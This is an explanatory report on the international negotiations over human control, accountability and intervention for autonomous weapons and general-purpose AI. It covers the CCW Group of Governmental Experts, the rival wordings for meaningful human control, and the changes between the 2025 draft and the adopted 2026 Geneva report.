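# Human oversight, accountability and the ability to intervene in international diplomacy on military and general-purpose AI

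## The forums, the law and the basic terms

Since 2013 governments have been negotiating over autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without a person choosing each one. Since 2023 they have also held summits on the large AI models behind chatbots and coding agents. Three demands recur in both sets of talks: that people control or oversee what an AI system does, that someone answers for the harm it causes, and that someone can intervene to stop it. Few governments object to these demands in principle, but they disagree about what each requires in practice and whether it should be legally binding. As of late 2026, no treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class.

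### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. A standard example is the close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that a warship carries against incoming missiles. Its sensors measure what is approaching, and software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as a certain speed, direction and radar signature. If they match, the gun fires without the crew having chosen that missile as the target. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. A landmine also fits the definition, with pressure underfoot as its target profile. A missile that steers itself to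 a target somebody chose before launch does not fit. The Geneva negotiators use a narrower term, lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS).

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. The United States has reportedly used AI to identify targets in the Middle East, and Swissinfo pointed out that this does not rule out human control. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's legal analysis of autonomous weapons does not cover them. So a rule on autonomous weapons can fail to cover a targeting program as long as a person gives the final order, however little that person checks its recommendations.

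A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, can do many tasks, and other systems are built on top of it. The best-known are OpenAI's GPT models, which run the chatbot ChatGPT. The same model can draft a letter, write software or summarise intelligence reports for a headquarters, and the developer may not know about the last use. An international expert report sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It is less clear who is supposed to be in charge of a general-purpose model than of a naval gun, because the candidates include the developer, the company that built a product on it and the user.

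### Control, accountability and intervention

Human control is the power of people to determine what a system does and what effects it has. They can exercise it through the system's design, limits on its use, or action while it runs. Human oversight means monitoring and checking how a system works or what it produces, with the authority and means to correct it. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person, organisation or state to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The ability to intervene is the practical means to alter, abort or shut down a system in time to affect the outcome.

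Diplomats often run these together, but each can exist without the others. Three invented cases show how.

A commander can have control over a weapon without being able to intervene after it is deployed or being held accountable for it. Suppose a navy closes an area of sea to shipping and lays mines there that respond only to the sound of one class of enemy warship and go inert after ten days. The commander has quite tight control over what the mines can hit, but nobody can recall them from the seabed. If the navy also keeps no records and denies having laid them, nobody will answer for a mistake.

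Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its sensors match something to a target profile. Its software behaves in ways the operators cannot predict, and it has no radio link. It hits an ambulance. The government admits the launch, publishes an inquiry, compensates the families and punishes the officer who gave the order. Accountability is then about as complete as it can be, even though nobody ever controlled the weapon or had a way to stop it.

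In the last case, which is civilian, a cloud company rents servers to a customer who runs a group of AI agents on them. A technician at the company can cut the power in seconds, but does not know what the agents are doing and has no duty to find out. The contract disclaims all liability. The company can therefore intervene, but it does not oversee the agents or accept accountability for them.

In working systems, oversight, accountability and the ability to intervene depend on each other. Punishing the officer in the second case looks unfair, or at least incomplete, because the officer could neither foresee the strike nor prevent it. An off-switch is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Militaries seem to know this. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that crews of close-in guns can cancel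 or suspend an attack. Mines are the long-standing exception, and armed forces have used them far less restrictively.

### The rules of war that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules on attacks that matter here and one on new weapons.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering also have protection.
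- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.
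- **Review of new weapons.** Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The first three bind every state as customary law, which is law that grows out of consistent state practice. Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol. The United States is not a party, although it conducts its own legal reviews. States review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was.

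None of these rules mentions autonomy, but the ICRC argues that they presuppose a person judging a particular attack in its context. It says autonomous weapons make this hard because the user does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. Before activation, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC accordingly treats the attack as beginning at activation, but concedes that opinions differ and that one could also date it from the moment something triggers the sensors.

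An example in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows why timing matters. A civilian bus that carries troops is a lawful target while it carries them. It stops being one after it drops them off and returns to civilian service, but a target profile fixed that morning will not reflect the change. A tank's status does not change this way during the day. People are even harder to classify than the bus, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it to a sensor.

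The strength of this argument depends on the weapon. A commander has much more to foresee when a drone hunts for trucks across a populated district for hours than when a naval gun runs for a few minutes over empty sea. Russia draws a different conclusion from the same law. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that IHL applies fully to such weapons and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also called human control important, but wanted each state to choose what form it takes.

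### Where governments negotiate

The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to the Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation*, its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years.

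At the 2016 review conference, the treaty's member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group is a meeting of government delegations, despite its name. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups can also attend, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on successive drafts by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Delegates called these drafts the rolling text.

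The CCW and its GGE decide by consensus. A text passes if no party formally objects, so one government can stop it. In 2021 the group could not agree on how to describe its own discussions, and the chair's summary went into an annex. Consensus also shapes the texts that pass. After the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. The document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), shows a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption. The advantage of the rule is that an adopted text has, at least formally, the support of the states most likely to build these weapons.

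Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly. A draft resolution on disarmament first needs a majority in the First Committee. It then goes to the full Assembly, which votes again by simple majority, or by two-thirds on questions it treats as important. In 2023 Austria and 43 co-sponsors introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC counted 164 states in favour in the committee vote. Five voted against, and under the Geneva rule a single objection would have blocked the resolution.

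The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI more broadly, including decision-support systems. The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first in The Hague in February 2023, and the ICRC saw it as a sign of appetite for political action. At these summits, the hosts prepare a text and each government decides whether to endorse it, rather than voting on it.

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 work the same way. They mainly cover general-purpose models, and AI companies take part. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement, and the other governments issued it without them.

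The newest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 and scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. All member states can take part, alongside companies and civil society. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI and produces a summary by the co-chairs rather than a text that governments negotiate.

Under this division of labour, the UN dialogue cannot consider an army's use of a general-purpose model for planning or targeting, because that use is military. The GGE covers it only if the result is a weapon of the kind in its mandate. Otherwise, only the REAIM summits and the First Committee can discuss it, and neither can make binding decisions.

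### What each kind of text obliges a state to do

A treaty binds only the states that join it, although other states are bound by any of its rules that are also customary law. A party that breaks the treaty commits an internationally wrongful act and owes reparation.

A protocol here is a treaty attached to another treaty. CCW members choose which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two, so a state can belong to the convention without having accepted the ban on blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that accepted it. If the parties never conclude one, existing IHL remains the only safeguard, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons*.

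A General Assembly resolution on disarmament is a recommendation and is worded as one. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly "underlines", "encourages", "stresses" and "calls upon". It "decides" only to put the subject on the agenda of its next session. States that vote in favour take on no legal duty, but they go on record, and later negotiators can cite their position.

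A political commitment, such as the Bletchley Declaration, is a declaration or pledge that does not legally bind the states or companies that make it. A government that ignores its pledge may face embarrassment or lose the trust of partners, but no court can enforce the pledge. Governments sometimes prefer this form because it is quick and needs no ratification by parliament, and sometimes because it does not bind them.

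The GGE's 2026 report does not fit neatly into any of these. It contains a "set of elements of an instrument", which the group adopted by consensus, expressly without prejudging whether the instrument will be binding. Some delegations sought to keep that question open. Türkiye put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL, according to the UN transcript of its statement.

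### Timeline, 2013 to November 2026

- **November 2013:** CCW parties agree to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Three such meetings follow, from 2014 to 2016.
- **December 2016:** The Fifth Review Conference of the CCW sets up the GGE, which first meets in November 2017.
- **November 2019:** CCW parties endorse the GGE's guiding principles.
- **February 2023:** The first REAIM summit takes place in The Hague.
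- **October 2023:** The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, an appeal the president recalled in ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025).
- **November 2023:** The first AI summit meets at Bletchley Park. In Geneva, CCW parties instruct the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus.
- **22 December 2023:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Others follow in December 2024 and December 2025.
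- **August 2025:** The General Assembly creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- **4 September 2026:** The GGE adopts its final report, with the set of elements, by consensus.
- **21 November 2026:** The Seventh Review Conference gives the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument and leaves its legal force undecided, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

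## What states mean by meaningful human control

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed the promise and read it as ruling out fully autonomous weapons, but thought official doctrine cast doubt on it. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described an unmanned aircraft firing based on its own sensors without asking anyone. The ministry considered this "entirely legal" as long as the system assessed the rules of war properly. Someone would still have set the parameters of the aircraft's mission beforehand, but Article 36 did not think this alone was enough control.

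The group therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed the minimum requirements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. An operator has to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for its outcome. Control also has to cover each attack separately. A single attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon moves on to attacks that need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Article 36 (2015) later told British MPs, more briefly, that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

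The British government did not adopt the phrase "meaningful human control". In June 2013 a minister said that a few defensive systems could run automatically but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters", according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). The campaign group Article 36 had already called this insufficient. The idea had support at the UN, where Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Campaigners later used the phrase in Geneva. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC),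 defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

### The rival wordings

Delegates have since proposed many alternatives to "meaningful human control". In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) found "appropriate", "sufficient" and "adequate" paired with judgement, supervision, involvement and authority. They thought that all these terms express the same basic concern and that the real disagreement is about how and when people should exercise control. That is fair, but the choice of words also affects which weapons a state could use.

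The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgement", which comes from a Pentagon directive. It calls for judgement rather than control, and "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum. The United States explained its position at an online GGE consultation in May 2025, which Varella (2025) recorded for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. The delegation argued that no treaty or customary rule requires human control as such, that control is one of several ways to comply with the law, and that states read these terms so differently that a shared label would only add confusion. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules and concrete measures instead.

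The chair's compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means the kind and amount of control required depend on the situation. The UK had used a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", in its defence AI strategy, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. In May 2025 Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the ICRC supported the chair's wording. Austria and Belgium also supported it but preferred "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

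Britain and Australia supported human control but agreed with the Americans that existing law contains no separate duty to maintain it. They defended control as a way to comply with existing duties. Austria answered that states are free to make new rules, as they did for cluster munitions. By September 2026 the American delegation was praising the GGE's agreed elements for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. The United States seems to have objected to control as a separate duty, since it accepted the word once the text tied it to existing law.

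Russia said in 2025 that the chair's phrase had no general relation to international law and was too subjective. It accepts that control matters and named ways to exercise it: limits on targets, duration, area and scale; timely intervention; deactivation; and realistic testing. But it insists that each state should choose among these measures, a position it repeated in September 2026.

China and India have been less specific. In a short statement at the same September meeting, China's delegate welcomed the GGE's report and supported further rules for new technologies within the convention, but did not mention human control. India spoke at more length but did not define control. It asked that rules not impede legitimate research or stigmatise the technology, pointed out that states "inhabit different security realities", and suggested that the group compare how states apply the agreed elements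 at home. This leaves a lot to national choice, though India did not claim the same discretion as Russia. Panama, by contrast, regretted that the report no longer included guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice.

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. An army sends a drone to hunt military trucks for six hours. The drone can strike several times, and nobody watches it after launch. IHL applies whichever phrase states adopt, and IHL alone might well forbid using the drone over a town. The table gives a plain reading of what each phrase would add to IHL.

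| Wording | Over a town | Over an empty desert |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks (Article 36) | Forbidden | Doubtful, because each strike may need its own decision |
| Appropriate levels of human judgement (United States) | Allowed if a commander's judgement before launch was adequate | Allowed on the same condition |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (the GGE chair) | Very probably forbidden | Allowed, with limits on targets, area and time |
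| Human control in forms each state chooses (Russia) | For the army's own government to decide | For the army's own government to decide |

The American wording concerns judgement rather than control, so it is not simply a weaker version of the others. An operator who can abort every strike but knows nothing about the people below has control, but a rule about judgement would forbid that. A commander who considers a launch carefully and then fires a weapon that nobody can limit has exercised judgement without control.

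Delegations that accept both "control" and "judgement" do not always mean the same things by them. South Africa's delegate said in May 2025 that control means engaging directly with the weapon, so that people oversee it throughout the targeting process, while judgement means deciding when, how and under what conditions to use it. For Australia, people exercise control through design, testing and the setting of parameters. The South African definition requires someone to watch the six-hour drone, while the Australian one might not. The American complaint about differing interpretations therefore has some merit, although it applies at least as much to "appropriate levels of human judgement".

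### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define control before asking which measures provide it. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. Under this theory, a person is responsible only if the process that leads to their action responds to reasons. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help, but cannot make themselves go out, does not meet this condition. The process must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and adapted both conditions to it.

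They called their version of responding to reasons "tracking", a term from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target. A system tracks P if two things hold:

- If P were true, the system would register that children are present.
- If P were false, it would not.

The system has to give the right answer in the situation it faces, and it would also have to do so if the facts were different. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but was later found to be responding to snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that recognised enemy trucks by the mud on the roads they use would have the same defect.

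To meet this condition, the weapon must track the relevant human reasons as well as the facts. If the presence of children is a reason to hold fire, the weapon must hold fire when children are present. No sensor is perfect, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to set a threshold for acceptable reliability.

"Tracing" is their version of the requirement that the process behind an action be the person's own. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. For a weapon, responsibility must trace back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects. That same person must be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible. If the programmers know the software's limits but regard its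 use as the army's responsibility, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software, nobody meets both requirements.

This bears on the dispute in Geneva. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must make a "near-time" decision to start each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks that NATO's targeting procedures can provide enough control even if nobody is involved when the weapon strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control can work at a distance in space and time, but doubted that commanders can currently do what such control requires. They cited former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before launch. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular battle, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with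 its software.

Under this theory, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and launches it for that reason, has it under meaningful human control, a consequence campaigners may not like. The weapon is responding to the commander's reasons, even though they are criminal. Control in this sense makes someone responsible for an attack but does not make the attack lawful. The theory also does not settle whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that this is a moral choice, so two governments could accept both conditions and still disagree about a particular weapon.

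### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Boulanin and colleagues started from the practical end and sorted control measures into three types.

Controls on the weapon itself restrict what it can attack, where, for how long and with what munitions. They can include a list of hospitals and schools it must not strike, or a mechanism that shuts it down if it leaves its assigned area. Such limits work best for targets that are military by nature, like warships, and poorly for a bridge or a house, which becomes a lawful target only through its use or location.

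Controls on the environment keep civilians and friendly forces away from the weapon. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and an army can put up fences. Such controls are often impossible in a populated area, and the commander still has a duty to judge the attack even after people have been cleared out.

Human supervision lets someone watch the weapon and intervene. It is the most flexible type of control and also the most expensive. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

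*N*<sub>h</sub> = *N*<sub>v</sub> + *N*<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, *N*<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and *N*<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and fifty such drones need 101. A state that wants swarms therefore has a strong reason to rely on advance limits instead.

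The three types can partly make up for one another. If civilians might wander into the area, the commander can shorten the mission or add a supervisor. Boulanin and colleagues think it matters most that the user has reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and exercises real judgement and intent over the use of force. Article 36 complained in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* that the draft then before the GGE contained many such limits but no clear requirement that users understand the system and its potential effects where they use it. This is a serious omission, because a commander who does not understand a weapon cannot tell which limits it needs.

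### The argument for requiring control

Most cases for a control requirement share a short argument:

1. The law of war requires judgements that a person has to make.
2. A person can judge an attack only if they can foresee its effects.
3. So people must keep a weapon's autonomy within bounds that let them foresee its effects.

Critics dispute that a person must make these judgements, arguing that better software could make them. The 2011 British doctrine note treated proportionality as a hard technical problem and expected AI capable of solving it in "less than 15 years", or by 2026. Some of the experts whom Boulanin and colleagues convened in 2019 also thought that only technology limits autonomy.

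Article 36 replied that proportionality has no correct answer for a machine to find. There is no formula for how many civilian deaths a destroyed bridge is worth. People have to weigh the two, defend their decision and accept criticism of it, and the law develops through those arguments. This reply is stronger than the argument about what machines can perceive. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank, which software could not understand in 2012. Current chatbots can explain the joke, but even a perfect machine could not answer for a decision, because the law places that duty on people. The reply shows that some person must make the judgement and answer for it, but not that a person must make a new judgement at every strike.

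One objection to the claim about foresight is that all weapons surprise their users. An artillery crew cannot know who will walk into the street while a shell is in the air. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the fog of war affects every weapon, but an artillery crew chooses the target, place and time, while the user of an autonomous weapon chooses none of these precisely. Software that keeps learning after activation adds to the uncertainty, because even its designers may not know what it will treat as a target. Boulanin and colleagues propose a standard of reasonable certainty, which the user of a naval gun can meet but the user of a drone that roams a city for hours probably cannot.

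One objection to this conclusion is that the bounds should loosen if software improves, so a permanent rule would outlast its purpose. The experts at the 2019 workshop disagreed about this, but both sides accepted all three types of control measure as a minimum for now. The rule also need not set fixed limits. A rule that requires reasonable certainty about effects would allow more autonomy wherever better technology or a simpler environment makes those effects easier to foresee. Changes after launch will remain a difficulty, because a commander cannot know at launch who will be near the target hours later.

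A separate objection, known as the dignity argument, is that it is wrong in itself for a machine to kill a person. Heyns told a CCW meeting in 2016 that letting machines determine when and where to use force against people reduces those people to objects, "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The argument also concerns mercy, because a soldier may spare an enemy whom the law would allow them to kill, whereas a weapon fires whenever its sensor data match the target profile. Programming the weapon to recognise a white flag would not restore that discretion.

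An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that shells and bombs do not treat their victims with much dignity either. Defenders can answer that somebody at least decided to use force against those people in that place. This difference is real, but how much it matters to the victims is open to doubt. The argument is strongest against weapons that target people and barely applies to guns that shoot down missiles. Applied strictly, it would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon except those aimed at uninhabited military objects. It still influences policy debate. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, argued for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

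Russia's delegate argued in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can significantly reduce harmful effects, but gave no evidence. The claim could still be true, since people also make terrible mistakes with weapons. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, which Boulanin and colleagues cite as a case of operators placing too little trust in an automated system. If a weapon reliably killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, anyone who judges by results would have a reason to use it, and anyone who objects on grounds of dignity would have to explain why the extra deaths are worth accepting. But a weapon that is safer on average can still be unsafe in a particular setting. The claim supports using autonomous weapons where they are known to do less harm, and finding that out requires many of the tests and limits that advocates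 of human control ask for.

### Before the attack or during it

In May 2025 the GGE's chair asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether "context-appropriate" means that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The chair also asked which features of the situation should determine how much control is necessary, and when.

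Varella recorded that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France described an "operational framework" that sets the mission's time, area and objectives in advance. An operator would monitor the system's reliability and could deactivate it where necessary and feasible. The ICRC's test was control over the weapon's effects, not constant physical control of the weapon. Austria wanted control in both development and engagement, and added that "indirect" describes the quality of control, not its timing.

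Human Rights Watch disagreed most clearly, saying that control should come "at the time of attack, not long before", because whether civilian harm is excessive depends on facts that change quickly. It also doubted that a kill switch makes control meaningful if the operator has too little time to use it.

Part of this dispute is about when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation. On that view, a commander who sets the limits and switches the weapon on has exercised control at the time of the attack, even if the strike comes five hours later. If the attack begins only when something triggers the sensors, nobody controlled the attack itself. Boulanin and colleagues also chose activation, reasoning that anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger from that moment. This choice makes it easier to argue that control in advance is enough, but they still required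 supervision in all but the most static and predictable conditions.

In answer to the chair's last question, Ireland listed the presence of civilians, the difficulty of distinguishing the target, and the system's capabilities and predictability. A weapon used on the open sea might need less direct control than one used in a city. Human Rights Watch warned that a weapon built for the open sea will not necessarily stay there, since weapons spread and people misuse them. This risk is a good reason to restrict production and transfer as well as use, but it does not show that control over a particular naval engagement was inadequate.

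The most defensible answer to the chair's question seems to be that control exercised in advance is enough when the facts that make a strike lawful will hold for as long as the weapon is active. If those facts might not hold, someone must be able to notice a change and act on it in time.

### Four test cases

The soldier who lays a pressure mine decides where it goes and can fence and mark the area, but nobody can supervise the mine. Its fuse responds to weight, so it cannot track the difference between a soldier and a child. It also fails Article 36's test, because whoever laid it has no information about the person who steps on it years later. Fences and warnings have not protected civilians well, and a 1997 treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines. Yet the United States told the GGE in May 2025 that simple contact mines do not belong in the group's work, because they explode on contact without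 identifying a target and other rules already cover them. South Korea agreed. The 2026 definition of LAWS includes "identifying", so on the American reading the rules on control do not cover these mines, even though people have almost no control over them once they are laid.

A ship's close-in gun passes nearly every test of meaningful human control, even though no one approves each shot. Incoming missiles are military by nature, the crew can switch the gun off, and ships can warn civilian aircraft away by radio. Article 36 noted in 2013 that the usual defence of such weapons rests on the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over where and for how long it runs. The gun could still fail in a crowded strait if the crew left it on automatic and a civilian aircraft matched its target profile.

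Israel's Harpy is the best-known radar-hunting loitering munition. It circles over an area until it detects the signal of an air-defence radar, then dives into it. The signal is good evidence that the target is military, but not of whether civilians are nearby. The munition may therefore handle distinction reasonably well but proportionality badly. Most supporters of "context-appropriate" control could accept it without a live link over a desert if the flight time were short. Over a city, they would want someone watching, and Human Rights Watch would want a human judgement at the time of the strike. Russia would leave the decision in both cases to the state that launched it.

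Austria warned in May 2025 that adding "identify" to the definition of an autonomous weapon would exclude all but one of the chair's five example loitering munitions. According to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), delegations were still using the word in two ways that September. Some meant recognising an object that matches a profile, as a radar-hunting munition does, while others meant creating the profile, which a person normally does. Under the second meaning, very few existing weapons would count as autonomous weapons.

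Suppose an operator selects a tank on a screen, enemy jamming cuts the connection, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. This drone is closer to a guided missile than to an autonomous weapon because a person selected the target. The operator can no longer call off the strike if a school bus pulls up beside the tank, but over a few seconds that risk may be small enough to judge in advance.

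If the tank then drives into a barn and the software searches for another tank, the drone is selecting a target without human intervention. The enemy's actions have turned it into an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, and the operator's intention to supervise it no longer helps. What matters is whether the designers or the commander had set the drone to abort, return or keep searching when the signal fails. If nobody in the chain of command knows which setting it has, the drone fails the tracing condition before launch.

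## What the 2026 Geneva text on autonomous weapons asks for

In 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should keep the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, review new ones for legality, and guard against hacking, theft and acquisition by terrorists. The GGE also agreed that the weapons should not be described as if they were human, that civilian technology should be protected, and that the CCW is an appropriate forum. The Italian Foreign Ministry describes the list as a basis for the group's later recommendations.

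Under the principles, human responsibility "must be retained", but human-machine interaction only "should ensure" lawful use, and it can take various forms at various stages. The principles also don't specify which weapons they cover. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks.

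The report that the group adopted in September 2026, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains a definition and a requirement of control, but it is considerably weaker than the draft delegates had at the start of the week.

### From the December draft to the adopted report

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The chair revised the text on 5 June 2026 and put the revision into a draft final report on 7 July. When the last session opened on 31 August, the chair told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Another draft followed on 3 September. The next evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past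 its deadline. The official adoption date is 4 September, but the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The report became public on 14 September. In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June text, which is substantially the same as the July draft, and found many safeguards missing from it. The table sets out the main changes.

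| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a LAWS | "Functionally integrated" parts that "can" identify, select and engage a target | Nearly the same | Parts "operating together" and "capable of" this, with loss of life as the result |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Deleted |
| Making or transferring weapons that have no lawful use | States "shall refrain" | Kept | Deleted |
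| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Attacks on military objects only | States should ensure this | Deleted | Apparently not restored |
| Number of attacks per mission | States should limit it | Kept | Deleted |
| Changes to the mission by the software | No significant change without human intervention | No substantial change unless a person makes or approves it | Deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
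| Fresh review after modifications | States should conduct one if the change is significant | Kept | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No mention | Required | Deleted |

Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Hankyoreh 21 reported that Israel, India and Türkiye also criticized particular clauses during the debates.

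### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and criticises this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

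The reference to loss of life came out of an argument, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 1 September, over the words "with lethal force". Israel and Greece wanted to include them. Belgium feared that they would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones, and Denmark pointed out that IHL has no test of lethality. Several states would have accepted "force" alone. The compromise relies on sub-paragraph 25(b), which in the December version kept a weapon within the definition even when used only to injure people or destroy objects. A drone that can kill a tank crew therefore still counts when it hits an empty tank, but a device that could never kill anyone seems to fall outside the definition.

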